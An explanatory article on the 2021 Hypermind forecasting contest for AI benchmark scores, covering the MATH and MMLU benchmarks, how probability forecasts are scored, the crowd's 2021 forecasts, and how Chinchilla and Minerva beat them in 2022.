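# The 2021 Hypermind forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU scores, and how its forecasts turned out

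## The two benchmarks and how a probability forecast is judged

The 2021 Hypermind forecasting contest was a paid competition to predict how well AI systems would score on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it with his research group in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Most of the later interest has gone to two of the benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). Scores on both rose far faster than the forecasters expected. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives their central forecast for MATH in June 2022 as 12.7%. The best system scored 50.3%.

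How bad that miss was depends on what the tests looked like in 2021 and how much uncertainty the forecasters had allowed around 12.7%.

### MATH

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, each with a full written solution. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, including Steinhardt, took the problems from contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME, and split them into 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The opening questions of the AMC 8, an exam for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

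In one of the easier sample problems, Tom has a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. There is one group with two yellow marbles, and there are 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 groups with two of the four colours, so the answer is 7.

A model has to produce that 7 itself, since there are no options to pick from. It writes its final answer inside a marker that draws a box, and a program compares the contents with the correct answer. The program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignores spaces and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. It does not check the working. Hendrycks and colleagues print one case in which a model reached the right minimum value, 8, through a wrong argument, and it would still have earned the point.

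The best score at release was 6.9%. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), achieved it after extra training on mathematical exercises and on MATH itself. GPT-3, OpenAI's successor with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% when the researchers showed it eight solved problems instead of training it further. Even on level 1, the best model scored only about 15%, and on level 5 it scored about 4%.

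In 2021, accuracy fell to 5.3% when the model wrote out its steps before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that an early mistake in the steps led to further mistakes. They expected written steps to help once models became more reliable.

For comparison, they gave 20 random test problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. A computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics solved 8, a student ambivalent about it solved 13, and two who like it solved 14 and 15. A participant with a perfect AMC 10 score and several appearances at the USA Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, as did a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only errors were arithmetic slips. These results are the source of the often-repeated human range of 40% to 90%. The range is rough because each problem was worth five percentage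 points and time was limited; the researchers thought an expert with enough time should get everything right. The blog Planned Obsolescence published a guess in 2023 that most college-educated adults would get well under half. The ban on calculators mattered too. In the discussion under Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one of the people who had collected the human scores pointed out that many AIME problems become far easier if a machine can run through a thousand candidate answers.

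Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect bigger models to close the gap. They calculated that, if the trend held, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters had raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases. The researchers concluded that large gains at a practical cost would need new algorithms.

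That is a long extrapolation from four small GPT-2 models, and it holds everything except size fixed. Another result in the same paper suggests that training data mattered too. A model with 0.1 billion parameters and extra mathematical training scored 5.4%, slightly ahead of a GPT-3 model that was 130 times larger, with 13 billion parameters, but lacked that training. Still, the paper's pessimism was conditional on the trend, and few people at the time thought it excessive. Jack Clark titled his item in the newsletter Import AI (2021) "The unbeatable MATH benchmark" and wrote that the field was a long way from solving it. Steinhardt recalled at least one person telling his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, a worry he partly shared. Models nearly solved the benchmark in less than four years. On 1 January 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus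 settled a question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, at 94.8%.

### MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is broader than MATH and was much easier for the models of 2021. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Steinhardt also co-authored this paper.

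One sample question, from high-school mathematics, is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The choices are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100, while subtracting 25 from 100 counts only one of them. To test GPT-3, the researchers put up to five solved questions from the same subject into the prompt (the text a model receives), followed by the new question. They took as the answer whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. This is called few-shot testing, in which the model sees a few examples but gets no further training.

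Blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so scores start from a much higher floor than on MATH. The largest GPT-3 got 43.9%, about what a model would score if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and were worst in subjects heavy in calculation. UnifiedQA, a smaller model previously trained on other question-answering datasets, reached 48.9% in the same paper, though 43.9% is usually given as the state of the art at release. Hendrycks and colleagues' public leaderboard for the test also lists a GPT-3 with additional training at 53.9%.

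Workers without special training on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5% on MMLU. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, and nobody took the whole test to produce it. Where the questions came from a real exam with published results, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score among test-takers, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Elsewhere they made what they call an educated guess, and then they combined the subjects. The result estimates how a group with a top candidate for every subject would score, which is higher than any one person could be expected to score. The method is not precise enough to justify the decimal place.

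The MMLU team were less pessimistic about scale than the MATH team would be a few months later. They wrote that it was unclear whether larger models alone would solve the test. By the estimates of the day, a model ten times larger needed about five times as much training text, and little text exists on the more esoteric subjects. Their results showed almost no trend that a forecaster could extrapolate, whereas MATH scores followed a nearly flat line as models grew. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, up to 13 billion parameters, all scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, no better than chance, while the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%.

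### Forecasts as distributions

Entrants in the contest gave a probability distribution rather than a single number, dividing 100% probability among all the scores the best system might reach. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. The 90% credible interval is the range that she gives a 90% chance of containing the result, usually with a 5% chance on each side. Once the result is known, its percentile is the share of her probability that lay below it, so if she had put 88% on lower scores, the result fell at her 88th percentile. A result near the 50th percentile means that her median was close, and a result at the 99.9th means that she had given a score that high only a 0.1% chance.

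A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. Over many questions, about nine in ten results should fall inside her 90% intervals. A single result outside an interval is weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a calibrated forecaster misses a tenth of the time, but a result far outside is stronger evidence. Repeated misses on the same benchmark are weaker evidence than the same number of misses on unrelated questions, because one wrong assumption can throw off the forecasts for every year.

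A forecaster can be calibrated and useless, for instance by giving very wide intervals every time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put the aim as making forecasts as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as calibration allows. To reward both qualities one needs a proper scoring rule: a payoff formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating what she truly believes. Their interval score is the easiest to work by hand. Written as a penalty, so that lower is better, it is

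$$\text{penalty} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance by which the result misses the interval})$$

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α is the probability the forecast gives to results outside it. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty is one point for each point of width plus 20 for each point by which the result falls outside.

The table compares two invented forecasts of one test score, both with a median of 30%. The narrow forecast has a 90% interval from 26% to 34%, and the wide one has a 90% interval from 10% to 50%. For two possible results, the table gives each forecast's penalty and its logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability density the forecast put on the exact result. Higher logarithmic scores are better, and the ones shown assume bell-shaped forecasts.

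| Result | Interval penalty, narrow | Interval penalty, wide | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8 | 40 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| 44% | 208 | 40 | −18.4 | −4.1 |

If the result is 31%, the narrow forecaster is 32 points ahead on the interval penalty. Her lead is gone by the time the result reaches 35.6%, and at 44% she is 168 points behind. Both forecasters had the same median, which was 14 percentage points below 44%. But the wide forecast gave a result at least that high about a 12% chance, while the narrow one gave it less than one chance in 200 million.

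The factor of 20 gives the forecaster a reason to report her honest 90% interval. Raising the top of the interval by one point always adds one point to her penalty for width, but it takes 20 points off her penalty for a miss whenever the result lands above the new top. This lowers her expected total penalty as long as she gives such a result more than a 5% chance. She should therefore stop when that chance is exactly 5%, which is where the top of an honest 90% interval belongs. The same reasoning fixes the bottom. The interval score ignores the shape of the forecast between the two ends. For whole distributions, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the logarithmic score among the strictly proper rules, under which any departure from one's true belief worsens the expected score.

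Scoring rules that sound fair can reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. Gneiting and Raftery tried several rules on 16,015 records of air-pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. The raw forecasts were too narrow, with typical errors about one and a half times what their spread implied. Gneiting and Raftery then rescaled the spread to find the width that scored best under each rule. Under the four proper rules, the best width was 1.62 to 2.41 times the original. Under two improper rules, which scored a forecast by the probability it placed on or close to the result, the best width was a twentieth of the original or less, so a forecaster would have done best by feigning near-certainty.

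Steinhardt notes that professional forecasters typically work under proper scoring rules, though the contest had its own payoffs. Good incentives do not stop forecasters from making their intervals too narrow. In his experience, most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be, and practice does not always fix this. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reviews several years of one forecaster's numerical predictions. He found that too many results fell in the most surprising 5% of his distributions and concluded that his tails were too short.

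## August 2021: the contest's rules and what the forecasters predicted

On 18 August 2021 Steinhardt wrote up the crowd's forecasts in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. Earlier that year his group had commissioned six questions, four on what AI systems would be able to do and two on the geopolitics of AI. Alex Wei, Collin Burns, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Dan Hendrycks wrote the questions. Hendrycks and Burns were also the first two authors on the papers that introduced MATH and MMLU.

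The questions asked for:

- the best score on MATH
- the best score on MMLU
- the best adversarially robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. This is the share of pictures that a system still labels correctly after someone has altered them slightly in order to fool it
- the best score on Something Something v2, a set of short videos of people handling everyday objects, in which the system has to name the action
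- how much larger or smaller China's largest machine-learning experiment would be than America's, measured by the computing power used
- how much computing power organisations would use for their largest experiments

Each question came in four versions, one for each target year.

Steinhardt later wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that what he had heard from other researchers about the pace of progress came largely from informal hallway conversations. The contest gave him dated probabilities from people with money at stake, which he could compare with his own expectations. The CIFAR-10 question also let him compare progress in ability with progress in robustness, which he regards as a safety property.

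### Hypermind and the money behind the contest

Hypermind is a forecasting company with roots in France and the United States, founded by Emile Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick. Servan-Schreiber described its business in an early 2021 interview with ActuIA, *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*. The company offers think tanks, large companies and governments a panel of several hundred forecasters with good records. It finds new forecasters through a prediction market that anyone can join. Hypermind (2026) explains that traders in this market start with equal amounts of play money and get no refills, so bad forecasters gradually lose their influence on the prices. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year.

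Steinhardt's questions had numerical answers, so they needed the format that Hypermind's *Reasoned probabilities powered by collective intelligence* calls "continuous", in which each forecaster enters a full probability distribution. Hypermind combined these distributions into one, and the medians Steinhardt published come from that combined distribution.

The exact formula Hypermind used for his questions is unclear. For at least one forecast about computing power, it asked 59 people for their own forecast and for a prediction of what the rest of the crowd would answer. It then gave extra weight to answers that were more popular than the crowd had predicted. The idea is that people who know something unusual often realise that others don't know it, so an answer that is more popular than expected may reflect information that a plain average would lose.

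In the interview, Servan-Schreiber gave two reasons to trust a combined forecast. One was a project with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in which several hundred public health professionals made predictions about 19 infectious diseases. Individually, he said, the experts were generally no more reliable than chance, while their combined forecast beat the best of them. The other was a piece of mathematics, Scott Page's diversity theorem. For a plain average of single-number forecasts, it is an identity:

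$$(\text{crowd's error})^2 = \text{average of the individual squared errors} - \text{variance of the forecasts}$$

Suppose three people predict scores of 5%, 10% and 24%, which average 13%. If the result is 12%, their squared errors average 65.7 and the variance of their predictions is 64.7. The difference of 1 is the squared error of the average prediction, so it is off by one point, while the individual predictions are typically off by about eight. If the result is 50%, the variance is still 64.7, but the squared errors average 1,433.7. The average prediction is then off by 37 points and the individual predictions are typically off by about 38, so averaging barely reduces the error.

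Under the theorem, disagreement makes a combined forecast more accurate for a given level of individual error, and it helps most when some people guess too high and others too low. Combining forecasts does little to correct a mistake that everyone shares. So Servan-Schreiber went too far in concluding that the more experts disagree on a complex subject, the more reliable their combined opinion is likely to be.

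Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, funded the contest. Steinhardt has confirmed this, and he guesses that Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind directly instead of making a grant to him. The money probably came from a $147,180 contract to support forecasts on AI development, which was awarded in March 2021 and is recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021). Open Philanthropy also gave Hypermind $121,124 for an AI tournament with Metaculus, but that one covered themes such as hardware and supercomputing and looks like a separate contest. If the larger contract paid only for Steinhardt's questions, about a fifth of it went on prizes. Steinhardt has also guessed that the main effect of the funding was that he used Hypermind instead of its competitor Good Judgment.

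Hypermind ran a separate, earlier contest in 2021 with the same funder, and it is easy to confuse with Steinhardt's. ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* (2021) describes that contest, which had 26 questions, was open from 16 February to 9 April 2021, and offered almost €6,000 in prizes. Its forecasts are not relevant to how Steinhardt's turned out.

His contest offered $5,000 in prizes for each of six questions, or $30,000 in all, and between 60 and 70 people took part. Hypermind put more of the money on later dates, from $3,000 for the 2022 results to $12,000 for 2025. If the 2022 money were split evenly among the questions, everyone who forecast MATH for June 2022 would be competing for a share of $500. One of the later arguments about why the forecasts missed was over whether such sums were enough to make people try hard.

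The prize pool was fixed, so forecasters who helped a rival improve a prediction reduced their own expected winnings. Eli Lifland, who took part and published his predictions, complained that this discouraged people from sharing their reasoning. He found very little discussion on the question pages.

A forecasting newsletter reported the contest's launch around the start of August. Entry was still open after Steinhardt's post on August 18, since Lifland had read that post when he wrote up his own forecasts. Steinhardt's later reviews don't give a closing date for this first round.

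Anyone could enter the contest, so neither of Steinhardt's labels for the participants fits well. In 2021 he called them professional forecasters, and in *AI forecasting two years in* he ranked them as "Hypermind superforecasters". A superforecaster is a generalist with a strong measured record. Some entrants may have had such records, but the contest didn't require one.

### Which scores counted

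Researchers can report a benchmark score in many ways, so the forecasters needed to know which scores would count. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) reproduces Hypermind's rules for MATH and MMLU.

On MATH, developers could train a model in any way that did not use the test set, so they could use the 7,500 training problems and any other mathematics they could find. The model could also write out its working before answering. This might have seemed unimportant in 2021, when writing out steps made scores slightly worse.

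The MMLU rule was stricter. Developers could not train a model specifically on any data from the MMLU dataset, though few-shot testing was still allowed. This makes some sense because MMLU is meant to test what a model has learned from general text, and training on MMLU's own questions would make that harder to measure. Metaculus later copied the rule's wording for its question *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* so that it would resolve the same way as Hypermind's.

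For both benchmarks, a company could keep its model private as long as it published the score. It could do so in a paper, either on the preprint server arXiv or at a major machine-learning conference, or in an official statement such as a blog post. The forecasters were therefore predicting the best published score. If a laboratory had a much better model in June but did not publish its score until July, that score would count only towards the following year.

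If it was unclear whether an MMLU result qualified, the organisers would defer to the test's public leaderboard. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases for MATH. He had commissioned the forecasting questions and co-authored the benchmark, and a year later he added his own forecasts. He admitted then that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to be both forecaster and judge, but he expected most cases to be clear.

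The rules set no limit on a model's size or cost, or on how many solutions it could try before choosing one. They also did not mention calculators, and in 2023 this led to a dispute in the comments under *AI forecasting two years in*. A reader had pointed to a high MATH score from a system that could run code. One of the people who had collected the human scores replied that such results should not count. Another commenter could find no such ban in the text of the Metaculus question, which repeats Hypermind's wording.

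### The forecasts

The table gives the medians of the crowd's forecasts from 2021.

| Benchmark | June 2022 | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 21% | 31% | 52% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially robust | 70.4% | – | – | – |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | – | – | – |

The dashes mark medians that the forecasters gave in 2021 but that can't be recovered from Steinhardt's later reviews, whose text gives only the 2022 figures for these benchmarks. The exact widths of the MMLU intervals can't be recovered from the reviews either. Steinhardt does report Hypermind medians for MMLU in 2023, but they come from the forecasts renewed in 2022, when the first results were already known.

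The MATH medians rise by about 6 points in the first year, then by 8, 10 and 21. Most of this acceleration comes from measuring progress in percentage points rather than by the ratio of right to wrong answers. At the 2021 score of 6.9%, a model got one problem right for every 13 or 14 it got wrong. At 52%, the median for 2025, it would get slightly more right than wrong. If the ratio grew by the same factor each year, it would nearly double annually, and the scores in between would be 12.7%, 22% and 36%. The crowd's medians were 12.7%, 21% and 31%, so it predicted close to steady growth, though its 2024 median was below that path.

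The forecast was still bold for its time, because the trend that Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated put even 40% beyond any model that could be built by 2025. A forecaster who put the median at 52% must have expected better training or new methods to produce much of the gain, or else distrusted the trend. Few of the Hypermind forecasters explained their reasoning, so it is hard to tell which of these they had in mind.

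The crowd was also fairly confident. For MATH in 2025, Steinhardt reported a confidence range of roughly 40% to 60%, though he warned that restrictions on what forecasters could enter might have made it artificially narrow. Twenty points is a narrow range for a score four years away, on a test where the best result so far was 6.9%. It leaves little probability that a method will fail completely or work much better than anyone expects.

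The MMLU forecast of 57.1% looks more or less ambitious depending on the starting point. Over about a year, it implied a gain of 13 points from GPT-3's few-shot score of 43.9%, about 7 from the 49.8% that Lifland took to be the state of the art, or about 3 from the leaderboard's 53.9%.

The crowd expected China's largest experiment to use more computing power than America's by 2025, although the American one was about six times larger at the time. The crowd also expected the computing power used in the largest experiments to keep growing at close to the pace OpenAI had measured in *AI and Compute*, doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, it would grow nearly elevenfold each year and more than 13,000-fold over four years. Lifland doubted that this growth could last. A commenter on Metaculus had persuaded him that companies would soon hit limits on how fast they could raise their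 spending.

### How Steinhardt and others reacted

Steinhardt thought the MATH forecasts rose too fast. He had expected the dataset to stay hard for some time, and he believed that most people would get less than half of the problems right. In his August 2021 post, he wrote that he would be pretty impressed by a system that solved more than half and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. He then worked out that the crowd's trend was consistent with 80% by about 2028, which he wrote "still just seems wild to me."

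If anything, he was slightly cautious about the date. If the ratio of right to wrong answers kept growing at the rate implied by the crowd's forecasts, the score would pass 80% in 2027.

He gave no forecast complete enough to score later, but he wrote that his uncertainty would have been high and that he was not sure the top of his range would have reached 50% for 2025. The crowd predicted faster progress on both MATH and MMLU than he would have, but he deferred to it, writing, "I assume the forecasters are right and not me". He wrote that he now expected more progress in AI over the next four years than he had before, and was very curious how the forecasters had arrived at their numbers.

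Lifland was sceptical too. He called MATH an extremely challenging dataset and put his medians for it below the crowd's. His medians for MMLU were also lower, but by a smaller margin. He predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress, a group from which he excluded only the question comparing the United States and China. On that question, he expected America to keep a reduced lead. He also wanted much wider distributions than the platform let him enter, and told readers to focus mainly on his medians.

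Some evidence that summer supported the sceptics. Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had just reviewed Metaculus's resolved AI questions. He tentatively found that forecasters there had expected slightly *more* progress than occurred, so his review gave no particular reason to think that a crowd would underestimate AI progress.

Lifland and Steinhardt disagreed mainly about how much to trust a crowd like this one. Lifland thought Steinhardt deferred to it too much, since anyone could answer the questions. This is a fair point about the crowd's credentials. The shortage of published reasoning strengthens it, because Steinhardt could not check whether the 52% came from a good argument or from people copying the curve on the screen. But deferring still helped him on MATH. It moved him towards predicting faster progress, and the crowd's forecast for June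 2022, though too low, was closer to the actual score than his own would have been.

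## June 2022: the first results and the models that produced them

The first target date was 30 June 2022. Steinhardt published the results soon afterwards in *AI forecasting one year in*, and the table shows them beside the crowd's median forecasts from 2021.

| Benchmark | Crowd's median | Result | Difference in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
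| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially robust | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |

The scores on CIFAR-10 and the video benchmark fell somewhat towards the edges of the crowd's distributions, but the crowd had given them a reasonable chance.

CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark to fall short of its median forecast. The forecasters had expected a gain of about four points, but there may have been no progress at all. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for systems that must withstand altered images, lists a score of 66.58% from March 2021, five months before Steinhardt wrote up the forecasts. This matches the result Steinhardt reports, to the decimal place he gives, so it is very likely the score used to settle the question. A later entry from 2021, trained with 100 million extra synthetic images, reached only 66.11%.

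### MMLU: from Gopher to Chinchilla

The best MMLU score passed the crowd's 2022 median more than six months early. In December 2021, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that it scored 60.0% on MMLU with five solved questions in the prompt. Their table lists the crowd's forecasts next to the human scores, including a 2021 forecast of 63.4% for June 2023 that is missing from Steinhardt's reviews. Gopher's score was about halfway between the crowd's forecasts for June 2022 and June 2023.

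Gopher was largely a bigger GPT-3. It had 1.6 times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), though DeepMind had filtered its text carefully. Rae and colleagues also trained five smaller models on the same text for the same number of tokens to measure the effect of size. Greater size helped most in subjects like medicine, science and the humanities, and much less in mathematics and logic. On MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical reasoning. Anyone who read the paper that December had good reason to raise their forecast for MMLU, but little reason to do so for MATH.

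The score that settled the MMLU question came in March 2022 from a second DeepMind model, Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained with about the same amount of computing power. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives its MMLU score as 67.5% in the summary and 67.6% in the results table. The contest used 67.5%.

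Chinchilla did better because it had learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as Gopher. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. With a fixed budget *C*, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for how well each combination would do:

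$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss, its limited training text adds 0.25, and both exponents are 0.3. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size multiplies the first part by about 1.5, to 0.076. Training on four times as much text then uses the same total compute as before and divides the second part by the same factor, to 0.165. The two parts now add up to 0.24 instead of 0.30. Gopher was similarly unbalanced, with far more parameters than it could make use of given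 the amount of text it was trained on.

Laboratories had been building such models because of research from 2020, in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers trained GPT-3, Gopher and several competitors on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance between model size and text in three ways, and found each time that the two should grow about equally. A developer with ten times the computing power should therefore train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text.

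They traced part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group scheduled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers gradually reduce this rate during training, and a model does best if the reduction finishes when its training does. Kaplan's group used one schedule for every model and read off results partway through, so short runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. This distorted the estimate of how model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Most of the models Kaplan's group trained were also much smaller.

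One of the three methods estimated that the best model for Gopher's training budget would have 67 billion parameters and be trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. A model of Gopher's size would have been the best choice only with 17 times as much computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one. The rule is meant only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and developers now often use many more tokens per parameter to get small models that are cheap to run.

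Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied in two, and did worse in college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. It scored above 90% in four subjects, including US foreign policy, where GPT-3 had scored 69%.

The comparison between the two models is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm and the way it split text into tokens, and it could afford only two training runs at this scale. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted before training Chinchilla that a smaller model would do better, and it did on nearly every test they tried. The MMLU score rose by 7.5 points with almost no increase in computing power, so a forecast based on how fast training budgets were growing would have missed this gain.

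### MATH: how Minerva reached 50.3%

Until 30 June 2022, the best published score on MATH was still the 6.9% from the paper that introduced the benchmark in March 2021. That day, *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022) announced a Google model of the same name that scored 50.3%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details.

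Minerva started from PaLM, a general language model that Google had built with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH, less than two points higher than the record-holding GPT-2 model, though it was 360 times the size. The trend that Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 implied a score of roughly 10% for a model this large. The result supports the 2021 pessimism about size alone, although the comparison is loose because GPT-2 had extra mathematical training and PaLM did not.

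The largest improvement came from further training on mathematical text. Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 118 gigabytes of it, about half from 1.2 million scientific papers on arXiv and half from web pages containing formulas. Developers usually clean web text before training on it, which often strips out mathematical symbols and formatting, so *x*² may become "x2". Lewkowycz and colleagues kept the code behind the formulas, so Minerva learned from complete equations. The largest model trained on about 26 billion tokens of this text, and its MATH score rose from 8.8% to 33.6%.

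The same training raised the smallest model's score from 1.5% to 14.1%. That put the 8-billion-parameter Minerva well ahead of a PaLM almost 70 times its size, and ahead of the crowd's median forecast for June 2022.

Chain-of-thought prompting also led Minerva to write out its working. The prompt contained four MATH problems with worked solutions, followed by the new problem. In one of the four, Terrell usually lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times, and the task is to find how many times he must lift two 15-pound weights to lift the same total weight. The solution calculates the usual total, 2 × 12 × 20 = 480 pounds, sets it equal to 30*n* and gets *n* = 16. Each solution ends with a stock sentence giving the final answer, followed by "I hope it is correct", which helped a program find the answer in Minerva's output.

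Minerva's results fit Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that written steps would start to help once models became more reliable, but it is hard to say how much the steps contributed. PaLM also had worked solutions in its prompt when it scored 8.8%, so the solutions did little for a model without Minerva's mathematical training.

The last technique was majority voting. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a developer can have it pick at random according to those probabilities, so running the same problem many times produces different solutions. Minerva's researchers generated up to 256 solutions for each problem, ignored the working and submitted the most common final answer. The first 64 solutions gave most of the benefit.

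| Size of Minerva | One solution | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Voting works because wrong solutions tend to disagree with each other, whereas correct ones all end in the same answer. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem that makes this precise. If the correct answer has probability *p*₁ on each attempt, and every wrong answer *k* has a lower probability *p*ₖ, then after *N* attempts

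$$\Pr(\text{the vote is correct}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

Suppose a model gets the correct answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong answers. By the formula, the vote is right at least 77% of the time with 64 attempts and more than 99.99% of the time with 256.

Voting hurts accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the correct answer has a 20% chance and some wrong answer has 30%, a companion result in the same theorem shows that a vote over 256 attempts has less than an 8% chance of being right, compared with 20% for a single attempt. With enough attempts, the majority-voting score is close to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

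For the largest model, mathematical training added 24.8 points and voting another 16.7. These figures depend on the order of the steps, because PaLM rarely reached the right answer and voting would probably have added much less before the mathematical training. Size also mattered, as going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added 6.9 points with voting. But the result depended little on having the largest model. With voting, even the smallest Minerva scored 25.4%, above the crowd's median for June 2023.

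The paper also compares the smallest Minerva model with the middle one. To find *n* when √400 = √81 + √*n*, the smallest model dropped the square roots and answered 319. The middle one worked out that 20 = 9 + √*n* and correctly answered 121. Of 216 problems on which the two models' votes were fairly decisive and exactly one model was right, the larger model was right on 201. The smaller model's errors on those 201 were mostly faulty reasoning (82) and faulty calculation (70).

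A jump this large could mean that the answers were in Minerva's training data. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for this using the 62-billion-parameter model. They took the 100 problems it had answered correctly with the strongest votes, searched the mathematical web pages for similar text, and found none of the problems in the 250 closest matches. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems it had solved, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Twenty problems is a small sample, but these checks should have detected enough memorisation to explain a jump from 7% to 50%.

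After reading solutions to 100 problems, the researchers estimated that about 8% of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model's correct answers had flawed working. The share was 30% on the hardest problems, at level 5. MATH is scored only on final answers, so this doesn't affect the contest result, but grading the working as well would have lowered the score slightly.

The contest's rules allowed all of these methods. The later dispute about calculators doesn't affect the result, because Minerva had no calculator and couldn't run code.

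### If the question had closed a day earlier

Minerva was released on the day the first forecasts resolved, which Steinhardt heard was a coincidence. If the deadline had been 29 June, the MATH question would almost certainly have resolved at 6.9%, which Lewkowycz and colleagues list as the best published result before theirs. An earlier project by Iddo Drori and colleagues had a language model write programs that solved university and MATH problems, but it used only 90 problems from MATH, so its results were not comparable with scores on the full 5,000-problem test.

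The crowd's median forecast for MATH was 37.6 points too low, but it would have been 5.8 points too high if the contest had resolved a day earlier, when the record was still 6.9%. The record can't go down, so 6.9% would have been the lowest possible result, and people would probably have cited the contest as a case of forecasters expecting too much of AI.

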